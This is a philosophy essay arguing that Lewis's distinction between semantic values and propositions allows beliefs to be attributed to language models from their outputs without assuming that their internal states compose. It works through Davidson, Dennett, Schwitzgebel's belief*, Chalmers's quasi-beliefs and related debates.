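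Yli-Vakkuri also has an argument that does not assume that propositions are sets of worlds. It uses numbered pronouns, such as "he₁" and "he₂", which sound alike but which different quantifiers bind. He makes four assumptions, which come to the following for the verb "smokes":

1. Sentences that express the same proposition in a context are true in the same worlds.
2. Logically equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds.
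3. Whoever "he₁" refers to, "He₁ smokes" and "Someone₁ is such that he₁ smokes" are not true in exactly the same worlds.
4. In some context, "He₁ smokes" and "He₂ smokes" express the same proposition.

Suppose propositions compose, and take a context in which both pronouns refer to Tim and the two sentences express the same proposition. If we put "Someone₁ is such that" in front of each, the results must also express the same proposition. In "Someone₁ is such that he₂ smokes", the quantifier binds nothing, so the sentence is equivalent to "He₂ smokes" and is true exactly where Tim smokes. "Someone₁ is such that he₁ smokes" must therefore also be true exactly where Tim smokes, which contradicts the third assumption.

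Noam Chomsky has claimed that natural languages do not allow quantifiers that bind nothing, but Yli-Vakkuri can make the same point without such quantifiers. "Every philosopher believes that he is an elegant writer" can mean that every philosopher believes Tim is an elegant writer, or that each believes this of himself. If "he₁ is an elegant writer" and "he₂ is an elegant writer" express the same proposition in some context, and propositions compose, then the two readings should be true in the same worlds, but they are not.

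### Glanzberg and King's rule for quantifiers

Glanzberg and King answer a version of this argument that Rabern published in 2013. In Rabern's proposed grammar, the semantic value of every expression depends on an assignment. Even the value of a name such as "Eros" is a function from assignments to individuals. Glanzberg and King think this misrepresents what names do and what speakers understand by them. They prefer to keep the values simple and use more than one rule to combine them.

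One example is "Every student is such that John offended *x*". For simplicity they use truth values in place of propositions, so "John offended *x*" is true or false under the current assignment. Their rule produces a function that maps each individual to the truth value "John offended *x*" has when *x* is that individual and the rest of the assignment stays the same. "Every student" applies to this function, and the sentence is true if the function gives "true" for each student.

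Standard semantics already has a similar rule for verbs like "believes". Whether Mary believes that Jan is loyal depends on more than whether Jan is loyal. So in their textbook, Irene Heim and Angelika Kratzer use a rule that collects the truth values of "Jan is loyal" across all worlds and passes the resulting function to "believes". Glanzberg and King argue that if such rules are acceptable for worlds, they are also acceptable for variables.

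However, the new rule for quantifiers violates the ordinary composition principle, as Glanzberg and King acknowledge. Two clauses can both be true under the current assignment and still give different results under the same quantifier. Glanzberg and King respond that the principle should apply to the values a rule combines after adjusting them. By this standard, their grammar is compositional. They also argue that the usual reasons for wanting compositionality, such as the need to explain how people learn a language, support only a weaker principle than the one Rabern relies on.

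The adjusted value of a clause contains more information than its proposition under one assignment, and this extra information determines whether the quantified sentence is true. Rabern's grammar puts the information in the clause's semantic value, whereas Glanzberg and King's grammar generates it when it combines the clause with other expressions. Glanzberg and King's answer therefore keeps propositions identical to semantic values, but it does not show that propositions under a single assignment are enough for composition.

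They also accept that the clause under a quantifier is a schmentence rather than a sentence. Lewis had dismissed this reply, but they say there is independent evidence for it, since nobody can assert "John offended *x*" or the tenseless "Maggie be happy".

The claim is harder to defend for pronouns. Someone can say "He is an elegant writer" about Tim, and the same sentence can follow "Every philosopher believes that". Yli-Vakkuri notes that, on the version of this strategy he draws from King's work, the "he" that refers to Tim and the "he" bound by a quantifier must be different words that sound the same. Glanzberg and King argue that the two uses differ. When a teacher says "Every student hopes she passed the exam", it would be absurd to ask whom the context picks out as "she". This shows that pronouns have two uses, but a single word could have both.

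### Stojnić's demand for a connection

If semantic values and assertoric contents are different things, there must be some way to get from the first to the second. Otherwise a compositional grammar could not explain how people learn anything from sentences they have never heard before. In *On the Connection between Semantic Content and the Objects of Assertion*, Stojnić says that anyone who draws the distinction must provide a way to do this. She thinks Lewis does so by letting the context fix every feature of the index except the world, and she adds that the same method would work for variables if the context also supplied an assignment.

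She criticizes Stanley for extending the distinction to "necessarily". That word shifts the world, so by analogy one would have to fix the world as well. Only a truth value would then remain, so there would be just two things anyone could believe.

Rabern offers Stanley a different connection, which makes a sentence's truth depend on both the world we suppose to be actual and the world at which we evaluate the sentence. "Julius" refers to whoever invented the zip in the world we suppose to be actual. If Judson invented it in world *a* and someone else did in world *b*, then "Julius" refers to Judson when we suppose *a* to be actual, even if we evaluate the sentence at *b*.

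| World supposed actual | "Julius is Judson" at *a* | "Julius is Judson" at *b* | "The inventor of the zip is Judson" at *a* | "The inventor of the zip is Judson" at *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | true | true | true | false |
| *b* | false | false | true | false |

"Necessarily" depends on a whole row of the table. If *a* is actual, "Julius is Judson" is true at both worlds and the other sentence is not, so only the first is necessary. The *diagonal content* of a sentence depends only on the cases where the two worlds are the same. Both sentences are true when both worlds are *a* and false when both are *b*, so they have the same diagonal content, {*a*}. The full table determines this content, just as Lewis's semantic values determine his contents.

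Stojnić grants that this would connect the two levels, but she denies that people believe diagonal contents. If Jason says "I am in New Jersey" and someone answers "That's false", the answer is about Jason, whereas the diagonal content of his sentence is roughly that whoever is speaking is in New Jersey. Rabern replies that "that" can pick up different contents on different occasions, and that a theory of what people believe does not by itself explain how English reports beliefs. Lewis's distinction does not depend on who is right, because he does not need Stanley's claim about names.

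### Other accounts of what people believe

King and his critics mostly assume eternalism, the view that what someone believes does not change from true to false as time passes. Temporalists hold that the same proposition can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. If they are right, semantic values that vary with time could still be what people believe, and tense would give no reason to distinguish the two.

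Some conversations seem to support temporalism. In one of King's examples, someone says that America is the moral leader of the world, and another person replies, "That might have been true ten years ago, but it isn't now". King accepts that people often talk about contents whose truth can change over time, but he does not think that people believe or assert them.

Stojnić describes the usual case against temporalism, although she does not take a side. If someone correctly says on 15 April that it is raining, nobody can object the next day, when it is dry, that what she said is false. Similar problems arise for places. Someone who says in her office that the North Pole is about 3,400 miles away has not said something false just because she later travels there. A temporalist can reply that her remark was true when and where she made it. But then whether she was right depends on when and where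 she believed it, as well as on the content.

Temporalism also does not help with variables. Yli-Vakkuri (2012) argues in *Essays on Semantic Content and Context-Sensitivity* that the same reasoning would lead to propositions whose truth varies with assignments, which presumably nobody accepts. A person could not work out where the sun is shining from a belief that is true if *l* is Oslo and false if *l* is Lima.

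Structured propositions do more to weaken the original argument, because they are more fine-grained than sets of worlds. In his thesis, Yli-Vakkuri criticises arguments that use operators to draw conclusions about propositions, because they assume that propositions are coarse-grained. If "The sun is shining" and "The sun is shining in Oslo" express different structured propositions when Ingrid says them, we have no reason to expect the same result when we add "somewhere" to each. The drawback is that her hearer would form different beliefs depending on which sentence she chose, even though both give the same information about the weather.

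Variables cause trouble for structured propositions too. In King's theory, every variable contributes the same blank to a structure, and links between blanks show where a variable occurs more than once. "*x* smokes" and "*y* smokes" therefore have the same value. But replacing "*x* smokes" with "*y* smokes" in "*x* drinks and *x* smokes" removes a link, which changes the value of the whole. King answers that the two conjunctions have different syntax. Yli-Vakkuri objects that if this means different rules build them, English would need infinitely many rules for "and", since a conjunction can contain any number of variables.

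Another option is to let each variable stand for itself. But "someone smokes" would then express a different proposition depending on which variable the grammar used, and people who believe that someone smokes do not have beliefs about variables. Yli-Vakkuri shows how to avoid both problems by erasing a variable from the structure once a quantifier binds it. The resulting grammar is compositional and gives every complete sentence a structured proposition. However, the values of open clauses still contain variables, and those values are not propositions.

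### What each side has to assume

Lewis's original argument requires operators that attach to complete sentences and shift something other than the world. The evidence about tense makes it doubtful that there are such operators. If King's analysis is also right for places and standards of precision, the argument fails as Lewis stated it.

The argument from variables does not depend on such operators. It assumes the strict composition principle, and that the clause under a quantifier is the same kind of expression as a sentence people can assert. Glanzberg and King reject both premises and then appeal to simplicity. Both arguments for separating propositions from semantic values also assume that the truth of what people believe does not vary with the features in question, whether times, places or assignments.

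If the argument from variables succeeds, the semantic values of complete sentences are not propositions. Glanzberg and King hold that they are propositions, but even on their view the rules of the grammar must use more information about a clause than the proposition it expresses under one assignment. They also present their view as an empirical claim about natural languages. They allow that language could have evolved without propositions as semantic values, and their argument does not imply that speakers of such a language would have had no beliefs.

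Both sides can therefore accept that what people believe need not be what composes in their language. This is weaker than Lewis's conclusion, which was step 2 of the argument about belief attribution, but it can replace that step. Step 3 requires only that we can say which proposition someone believes without presupposing that propositions compose.

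## How can beliefs be attributed to a language model from its outputs?

Someone attributing beliefs to a language model can use a narrower or broader body of evidence. The narrowest is the text the model has produced. A broader one is its behavioural dispositions, which include what it would write in reply to prompts nobody has given it. The broadest is all the physical facts about the system, including its weights, activations and training history.

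A transcript alone shows little about what a model believes, because a model that wrote "Paris" might have written "Lyon" if the user had phrased the question differently. Philosophers who ask how to interpret a stranger therefore give the interpreter more evidence. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett relied on the stranger's behavioural dispositions and surroundings. Chalmers contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who has only behavioural facts, with Lewis's, who has all the physical facts. He adds an interpreter for AI systems who starts from computational facts such as the algorithm, weights and activations.

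Lewis's interpreter may therefore look inside the believer without assuming that the believer's internal states have recombinable parts. For example, an engineer with a complete record of a network's weights could calculate what the network would write in reply to any prompt without finding a state that stands for Paris.

### Lewis's interpretation of Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out, from those facts alone, what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. The facts cover Karl's brain, his movements, his history and what he would do in other circumstances. Lewis used the story to ask how far the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings, and he proposed six principles as constraints on the answer.

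| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for errors that his evidence and training make understandable |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | Karl tries to utter sentences only when they are true, and expects the same of the people he talks to |
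| Generativity | A finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of Karl's sentences |
| Manifestation | Karl can normally be brought to utter sentences that express what he believes |
| Triangle | Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Lewis hoped to state Rationalization in terms of decision theory. Of the things Karl could do at a given moment, the one he does should have the highest expected utility given the beliefs and desires we assign to him.

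Of the six principles, only Generativity concerns composition, and it constrains the meanings of Karl's sentences. None of the six requires his beliefs or brain states to have parts. Lewis also separated Karl's relation to a proposition from the proposition's relation to a sentence. In a typical attribution, Karl believes, to a certain degree and at a certain time, the proposition that a given sentence expresses in a given context. The sentence has words as parts, but we use it only to specify the proposition.

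Lewis later gave internal states a larger role. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he proposed that we interpret Karl's whole kind at once, using a scheme that assigns attitudes to individuals according to their physical state at a given moment. He compared this to a mass-produced pocket calculator. A hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of that make. A defective calculator in the same state also has that number in register 17, even though the state doesn't have its usual effects there. Similarly, Karl could believe that he is a fool even if this belief had odd effects in his case.

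On this account, a system's own outputs do not always determine what it believes. The scheme could still assign a proposition to each belief state as a whole, as one can with the detector states alpha and beta, which share no parts.

### Davidson's truth theories and Dennett's intentional stance

Davidson wanted to know what knowledge would be enough to understand another person's speech, and what evidence could support it. According to Gross, in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, his answer was a theory of truth for the speaker's language, based on evidence about which sentences the speaker holds true in which circumstances. Such a theory has clauses for words and for ways of combining them. A tiny part of one for English might be:

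- "Paris" refers to Paris, "Lyon" refers to Lyon, and "France" refers to France.
- "*a* is the capital of *b*" is true if and only if what *a* refers to is the capital of what *b* refers to.
- "It is not the case that *S*" is true if and only if *S* is not true.

These clauses imply that "It is not the case that Lyon is the capital of France" is true if and only if Lyon is not the capital of France. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that such a theory is meant to show how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words.

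The sentences a person holds true depend on both what she means and what she believes, so they don't reveal either one separately. If a stranger holds true the sentence "Lyon is the capital of France", she may be wrong about France, or she may use "Lyon" as a name for Paris. If she also holds true "The Eiffel Tower is in Lyon" and "The Seine flows through Lyon", it is more charitable to conclude that she uses "Lyon" to refer to Paris. Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter cannot start with detailed information about a speaker's beliefs, and so has to interpret her words and identify some of her beliefs at the same time.

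Davidson's theory is compositional, but it describes the stranger's language rather than her brain. Lewis remarked that word meanings are a "by-product" of Davidson's method, because the interpreter needs them to generate the truth conditions of whole sentences. Even if knowing the theory would be enough to understand her, it doesn't follow that she stores its clauses in her head, just as an astronomer can use equations to predict a planet's orbit although the planet doesn't contain them.

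Dennett's *intentional stance* is a way to attribute beliefs to a system without a theory of its language. *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, by DeVita, quotes his instructions. We first treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. We then work out what it ought to desire, and predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Someone playing against a chess computer takes this stance when she expects it to protect its queen.

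Interpretationism, which comes mainly from Davidson and Dennett, is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, whether a system has a belief depends on a pattern in its behaviour as a whole. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that the view does not require any particular internal correlate of a belief, such as a neuron.

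### The procedure for one model and one proposition

A language model is easier to interpret than Karl in one respect, because it writes in a language the interpreter already knows. She can start by assuming that its words have their usual English meanings, and revise this assumption if the resulting interpretation makes no sense.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model believes that Paris is the capital of France. She collects sentences the model writes in several conversations and uses a compositional grammar of English to obtain their semantic values. The context of the conversation then determines which proposition each sentence expresses.

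| Output | What the context supplies | Proposition |
|---|---|---|
| It's Paris. | "It" stands for the capital of France | Paris is the capital of France |
| She will need a flat in Paris. | "She" refers to Ana, who has a new job in the French capital | Ana will need a flat in Paris |
| No, Lyon isn't. | The missing words are "the capital of France" | Lyon is not the capital of France |

The interpreter then looks for beliefs and aims that would make it reasonable for the model to write these sentences. If the model believes that Paris is the capital of France and aims to give users true and helpful answers, it has a good reason to write all three, though for the sentence about Ana it must also believe that people usually live near their work.

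An interpreter has to assign aims as well as beliefs because a model does not always write what it believes. Suppose a user asks for a story in which a pupil gets the capital of France wrong, and the model has the pupil answer "Lyon". This doesn't count against the model believing that the capital is Paris, because a model with that belief and the aim of writing the story the user wants has a good reason to choose another city.

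Only the interpreter's grammar has to be compositional in this procedure. When she assigns beliefs, she works with propositions and no longer needs to know which words expressed them. With a phrasebook that paired every sentence and context with a proposition, she could assign exactly the same beliefs without a grammar. A grammar is more practical because no phrasebook could list everything the model might write. Whether the model could write so many different sentences without recombinable parts of its own is a separate question about what causes its behaviour.

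In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a numerical version of this way of assigning beliefs. They treated a model's degree of belief in a proposition as a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, and asked whether this one number could predict many different outputs. They used three kinds of problem: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result. For each kind, they asked each model for 16 outputs on each of 500 cases. Some were probability estimates, and others were decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at certain odds.

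If *p* is the probability that the model answers "yes" to a certain decision, their equation is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β · log(*z* / (1 − *z*)),

where α and β are constants for that decision. The equation allows *z* to influence a decision in only one direction. For example, if a higher degree of belief that the patient is ill ever makes the model more likely to order the test, it always does. Smolin and Wilder need some restriction like this, because a single number could otherwise encode any behaviour at all.

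Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. The predictions for the best models also remained accurate for kinds of instructions and problems that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit the equation. Replacing *z* with a pair of numbers did not detectably improve the predictions.

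The number *z* has no parts that stand for the patient or the disease, so the method attributes a degree of belief without assuming anything about internal structure. However, it deals with one proposition at a time, so it does not test whether a model that believes both that Ana works in the French capital and that the French capital is Paris will conclude that she works in Paris. Shared parts would be most likely to make a difference in inferences like this.

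### Schwitzgebel's belief\*

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel lists conditions for how steady a model's outputs must be before we can say that it believes something. He is defending *superficialism*, the view that what someone believes depends entirely on facts near the surface, rather than on deep facts about neurons or cognitive architecture. He counts Davidson and Dennett as superficialists. On their kind of view, he says, even a lump of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it would always act and react exactly like a person who believes this.

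Schwitzgebel's own surface is wider than behaviour. It includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of revulsion at the sight of the dungarees, and dispositions to draw inferences. Since it is so hard to tell whether an AI system is conscious, he introduces a second concept, belief\*, which leaves consciousness out. A language model might believe\* a proposition P if it meets these conditions:

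1. When someone asks it directly about P, it consistently outputs P or text with a similar content.
2. It frequently outputs P, or text with a similar content, when P is relevant to something else it is writing, such as the answer to a question about something that P supports.
3. It rarely outputs the negation of P, text that we would naturally read as a claim of ignorance about P, or the negation of something that follows straightforwardly from P and its other beliefs\*.
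4. When P and its other beliefs\* straightforwardly imply Q, and the truth of Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or enters a state that makes it easier to output Q later.
5. These dispositions are relatively stable unless the model receives new evidence against P.

Only condition 4 refers to an internal state, and Schwitzgebel identifies that state by its effect on later outputs, whatever it is made of. He deliberately leaves the conditions imprecise. Having a belief\*, like being an extravert, is a matter of degree, and he thinks an attribution need only be good enough for the purpose at hand.

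In March 2025 Schwitzgebel found that models met the conditions for believing some propositions but not others. ChatGPT 4.5 was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered iron, then worked out in the same reply that it was cobalt. But for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, he found the models' answers very stable and well connected to their implications. Smolin and Wilder's 2026 tests suggest that steady dispositions now extend well beyond common knowledge, at least in the most capable models.

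Schwitzgebel defends superficialism partly with examples. He imagines an alien that sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees and recoils in horror. It would never buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most people would say the alien believes the dungarees are hideous, however different its internal structure is from ours. If something had an architecture just like ours but never showed the slightest tendency to avoid, criticise or dislike plaid dungarees, most people would deny that it had this belief.

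Schwitzgebel also argues from what we want the word "belief" for. Suppose we reserved it for creatures with our own architecture and said that creatures with a different one merely "schmelieve" things. If one friend believed that plaid dungarees were hideous and another schmelieved it, we would still want a word for what they had in common, since it is our reason not to buy either of them a pair. We would also need that word for new acquaintances whose architecture we didn't know. Soon everybody would use that word, and he suggests that "believe" has had this broader meaning all along.

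### The objection from cognitive science

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum argued against Schwitzgebel's approach in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018). They think a scientific account of belief has to describe the architecture that produces a believer's dispositions, and they take beliefs to be relations to structured mental representations that people acquire, store and change. For example, someone who believes that the shops close at five will hurry at half past four, warn a visitor and be surprised to see a customer go in at six. The view is attractive because a single stored representation would explain why she acquires these dispositions together when she reads the sign on the door and loses them together when she learns that the sign is out of date.

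Schwitzgebel does not object to studying the architecture, but he replies that such research produces a science of human, or perhaps mammalian, belief. He thinks a general account of belief should not depend on details that aliens or AI systems might lack. He again compares belief to personality. It would be interesting to discover which neural mechanism makes people extraverted, but a person with a different mechanism and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted. He also thinks that searching for stored items leads to pseudo-problems, such as how many beliefs a person has.

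This reply is effective against the claim that belief requires a human architecture, but less so against the demand for an explanation, because something must still cause the dispositions to appear and disappear together. Schwitzgebel can accept that there is always such a cause but deny that having the belief consists in having that cause. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's claim that the stored representations are structured needs a separate argument, because an unstructured state could also have many effects.

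### The charge of attributing too much

If behaviour is enough for belief, very simple machines may have beliefs. A thermostat set to 70 degrees switches on the heating as if it believed the room was too cold and wanted it warmer. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, used simple rules to turn its users' remarks into questions, as if it wanted to hear more.

Lederman and Mahowald reply that the hypothesis that a system has beliefs must do well on three criteria taken together:

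- **Accuracy:** its predictions are mostly correct.
- **Power:** it makes predictions about a wide range of circumstances that we can specify independently.
- **Tractability:** its predictions are easy to derive.

The hypothesis that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is tractable but has no predictive power, because we can infer the desire only from the fall itself. ELIZA might fool someone for an hour, but a description of its rules would predict its replies, including its mistakes, more accurately than attributing beliefs to it would. Similarly, anyone who knows that a thermostat switches on below 70 degrees can already predict everything it does, so attributing a belief to it doesn't seem to help.

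Nobody can easily predict a language model's outputs from its weights. In Lederman and Mahowald's example, a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model infers that Lu does research, teaches students and reads French. Explaining these outputs by the model's training data and weights would be correct but far too complicated to use. They are much easier to predict if we suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has ordinary beliefs about such people. Lederman and Mahowald do not expect better research on models' internals to change this, just as advances in neuroscience have not made it less useful to explain people's actions by their beliefs.

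These criteria rule out apples and ELIZA but draw no sharp line, and Lederman and Mahowald accept that quite simple creatures may have beliefs. Chalmers is more permissive about thermostats. He thinks a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal, and he counts these as "generalized" propositional attitudes, though he allows that it may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

In a more recent paper, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids the question of whether behaviour is enough for belief. He notes that most philosophers think it is not, so he uses the interpretationist's definition of belief to define a new term. A system has a *quasi-belief* that P if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes P. Roughly, this means that the interpretation makes sense of what the system does and helps to predict what it will do in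 a wide range of cases. He calls this position *quasi-interpretivism*. Because it only defines a term, it implies nothing about whether language models have real beliefs, but quasi-beliefs can still help to explain what a model does. For example, a model that quasi-desires to help and quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful will, other things being equal, give that solution.

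Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the apartment. This is no longer an objection, because no one who attributes quasi-beliefs to the vacuum cleaner is claiming that it has a mind.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, argues that quasi-beliefs are so easy to attribute that we have reason to doubt the concept is worth having. He says that even ELIZA could be said to have quasi-desires, although the difference between ELIZA and a modern model does not feel like one of degree. Chalmers's definition partly answers this objection, because it requires an interpretation to help predict behaviour in a wide range of cases, and ELIZA's rules leave little to predict. Congdon also points out that a model's quasi-beliefs seem to reverse as soon as a user tells it to play a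 villain. An interpreter can often treat this as a change of aim rather than of belief, but needs further evidence to tell a role from a change of mind.

DeVita objects to words like "believe" because they suggest the psychology of living things, and he finds explanations in terms of quasi-beliefs hollow. He would say a model is in a "B-state" when it answers a query from information it acquired in training and attaches a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. This term avoids suggesting that the model has a human psychology, but anyone who uses it still has to interpret the model's sentences in the same way to say what information a given answer expresses.

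### Arguments from new names and correct answers

Lederman and Mahowald give another argument from a model's outputs, this time against *bibliotechnism*, the view that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and photocopiers, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Bibliotechnists must hold that a model's text gets its meaning only from the human text in its training data. Lederman and Mahowald think that even sentences nobody has written before can get their meaning this way. If a simple program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Plato", the resulting sentence is new and false, but it gets its meaning from the human uses of its words and from the structure of the original sentence.

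New names are harder to explain this way. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and list some facts. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if the model did the task properly, nobody in its training data had used the name for him, so it cannot have inherited this reference. In a second version of the task, the model draws a new picture from keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist before.

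The bibliotechnist might say that the reference comes from the intentions of some human outside the training data. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **People who rated the model's answers in training.** Models without this training could presumably do the task well enough, and their names would have an equal claim to refer.
- **The model's creators.** One team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model only to measure the probabilities of sentences. It would be odd if the name referred in one case and not in the other.
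- **The person who wrote the prompt.** A program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance.
- **The reader.** This is the most promising option, but it may make too many things meaningful. If a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the next day's weather from it, but the croak would not mean rain in English.

A standard theory of names, which goes back to Saul Kripke, holds that whoever introduces a name must intend to use it for a certain thing. If the model has intentions, this theory can explain the name "Marion Starlight" without being changed. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The evidence bears most directly on intentions, but a system could hardly intend to rename Robespierre without some beliefs about him.

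Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reason in the opposite direction in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They agree that literal meaning requires certain intentions, but find it implausible that language models have them, so they conclude that what models write has no literal meaning. The two sides disagree about whether it is more obvious that "Marion Starlight" refers to someone or that a language model has no intentions.

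If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, an interpreter cannot assume that a model's sentences express propositions. Lewis's method does not assume this, since it works out meanings and attitudes together and tests them by how well they fit the whole pattern. The conditions for belief\* do not assume it either, since they require only that people can naturally read the text as if a human had written it.

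Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, make the most direct argument from outputs to beliefs. They start from what they regard as a simple observation, that ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France and answers correctly. If something reliably gives correct answers to many different questions about a subject, they argue, it knows about that subject, and it believes whatever it knows. They also infer action from answering, and intentions and goals from action. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

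A critic can accept the observation but reject the links. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who agrees that the model Claude has correctly told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. They reply that we find out what people know in the same way, for example by setting exams. Unless Adam can point to a relevant difference, he is holding Claude to a special standard. He also leaves unexplained why Claude keeps getting such questions right.

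A more common response is that the model doesn't understand or answer anything because it is just predicting text. Cappelen and Dever object to the word "just". A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars, and a model could likewise both predict text and understand it. This analogy doesn't show that any given model does both, so their argument depends on whether "it answered my question" is an observation or an interpretation that a sceptic may reject. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) make the more modest claim that our ordinary habit of attributing beliefs to chatbots gives us a reason to accept these attributions, though further evidence could defeat it. They advise more caution about consciousness.

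Cappelen and Dever treat a model's answers as evidence that it has beliefs, and deny that they are defining belief in terms of behaviour. They compare the answers to the sight of Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, which is strong evidence that Jones is the murderer even though he could be standing there without having killed anyone. Similarly, a machine could conceivably give all the right answers and believe nothing, but this possibility does not make the answers worthless as evidence.

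Cappelen and Dever say, as one link in their argument, that anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean and how those meanings combine. This attributes to the model some knowledge *about* composition. It does not follow that the state of knowing this has recombinable parts, because a mental state need not share the properties of what it is about. But since Cappelen and Dever treat correct answers only as evidence of belief, philosophers who think that every belief is a structured internal representation could also accept their argument. They could agree that a model's answers are good evidence that it has beliefs, and infer that it probably has structured representations as well.

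## What does Lewis's distinction show about a believer's internal states?

Someone might argue that a language model with beliefs must have compositional internal states because the meanings of English sentences are compositional. On this argument, what people believe is what their sentences mean, so the contents of beliefs are compositional too, and a state with compositional content must itself have parts that combine. If a model believes that Paris is the capital of France, some part of its internal state would have to stand for Paris.

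Lewis's distinction blocks the step from compositional meanings to compositional contents. Semantic values compose in English, but people believe propositions, which need not compose. The distinction does not block the later step from contents to states, which fails because a state need not have the same structure as its content. For example, the detector states alpha and beta have the contents "P" and "P and Q". Beta's content is the overlap of alpha's content with another set of worlds, but the two states share no part, so alpha is not part of beta.

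The argument about belief attribution therefore depends less on Lewis's distinction than it seems to. Its first two steps are that belief is an attitude to a proposition and that propositions are not what composes in language. These are meant to show that attributing a belief does not presuppose composition (step 3), and that a system's outputs can support the attribution without assuming that its internal states compose (step 4). Even if propositions did compose, an interpreter could still say which proposition a system believes without knowing how the system stores it. Lewis's distinction removes one reason to expect compositional states, but the conclusion could be true without it.

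### When contents compose

Even on Lewis's account, many expressions form sentences whose propositions depend only on the propositions their parts express. As in the example of the four capitals, "not" gives the complement of a set of worlds, and "and" gives the overlap of two sets. "Necessarily" also needs only a set of worlds. If every world is possible relative to every other, "necessarily" gives the set of all worlds when applied to that set, and the empty set when applied to any other.

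These rules work because a content records the sentence's truth value at every index that differs from the context's own index only in its world. "Not" and "and" depend on the truth values at one such index at a time, and "necessarily" depends on the truth values at all of them. Only expressions like "somewhere" depend on truth values at other indices, which the content leaves out.

Whether propositions compose depends on which expressions a language has. In a language without tenses, variables or words like "somewhere", the proposition a sentence expresses could also be its semantic value. If English speakers stopped using all these expressions, the propositions their sentences express would begin to compose, but it would be strange if this changed how their brains stored the fact that it is sunny in Oslo. Lewis's result is about a public grammar and is not evidence for or against structure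 in anyone's mind.

The cases where contents do compose don't determine which parts a state should have, though a defender of compositional states might appeal to them. In the model with four worlds, the historian's belief that Paris is the capital of France and Bonn is not the capital of Germany has the content {1}. We can get {1} by taking the overlap of {1, 2} and {1, 3} or by removing {2, 3, 4} from the set of all worlds, and neither calculation uses anything that stands for Paris.

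### Testing the steps

Lewis later held that people believe properties rather than propositions, which conflicts with step 1. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* explains that Lewis took the contents of attitudes to be sets of *centred* worlds, which are worlds with a marked position, such as a person at a time. Stalnaker agrees that we need centred worlds to describe a believer's state, but keeps ordinary propositions as the contents.

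The argument works whether the content of a belief is a proposition or a property. On Lewis's view, Ingrid believes that she is hungry by ascribing the property of being hungry to herself. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, hold that nobody can translate this property into a proposition, since the two are different kinds of content, but that the property maps naturally to one. Ingrid is right to ascribe hunger to herself if and only if Ingrid is hungry, so the property maps to the proposition that Ingrid is hungry. We can replace "proposition" with "property" in step 1 without affecting the later steps, because properties also fail to compose under "somewhere".

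Cappelen and Dever raise a more serious problem for applying step 1 to AI systems. The English syntax of a model's output does not guarantee that its content has a matching structure, or that it is true or false at all. A model such as GPT-3 might express only constraints on probabilities, if it expresses anything. It would then have no beliefs in the sense of step 1, because there would be no propositions for it to believe. An interpreter who attributes propositions to a model therefore assumes that its content is propositional, though she can test this assumption by how well the attributions predict what the model writes.

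Critics of Lewis weakened step 2 to the claim that what people believe need not be what composes in their language. This weaker claim is enough for step 3, but step 3 also depends on what "presuppose" means. For thousands of years, people could truly and justifiably say that a jug contained water without having any view about hydrogen or evidence of it. But nothing is water unless it contains hydrogen, so a chemist who found none in the jug would have shown that they were wrong.

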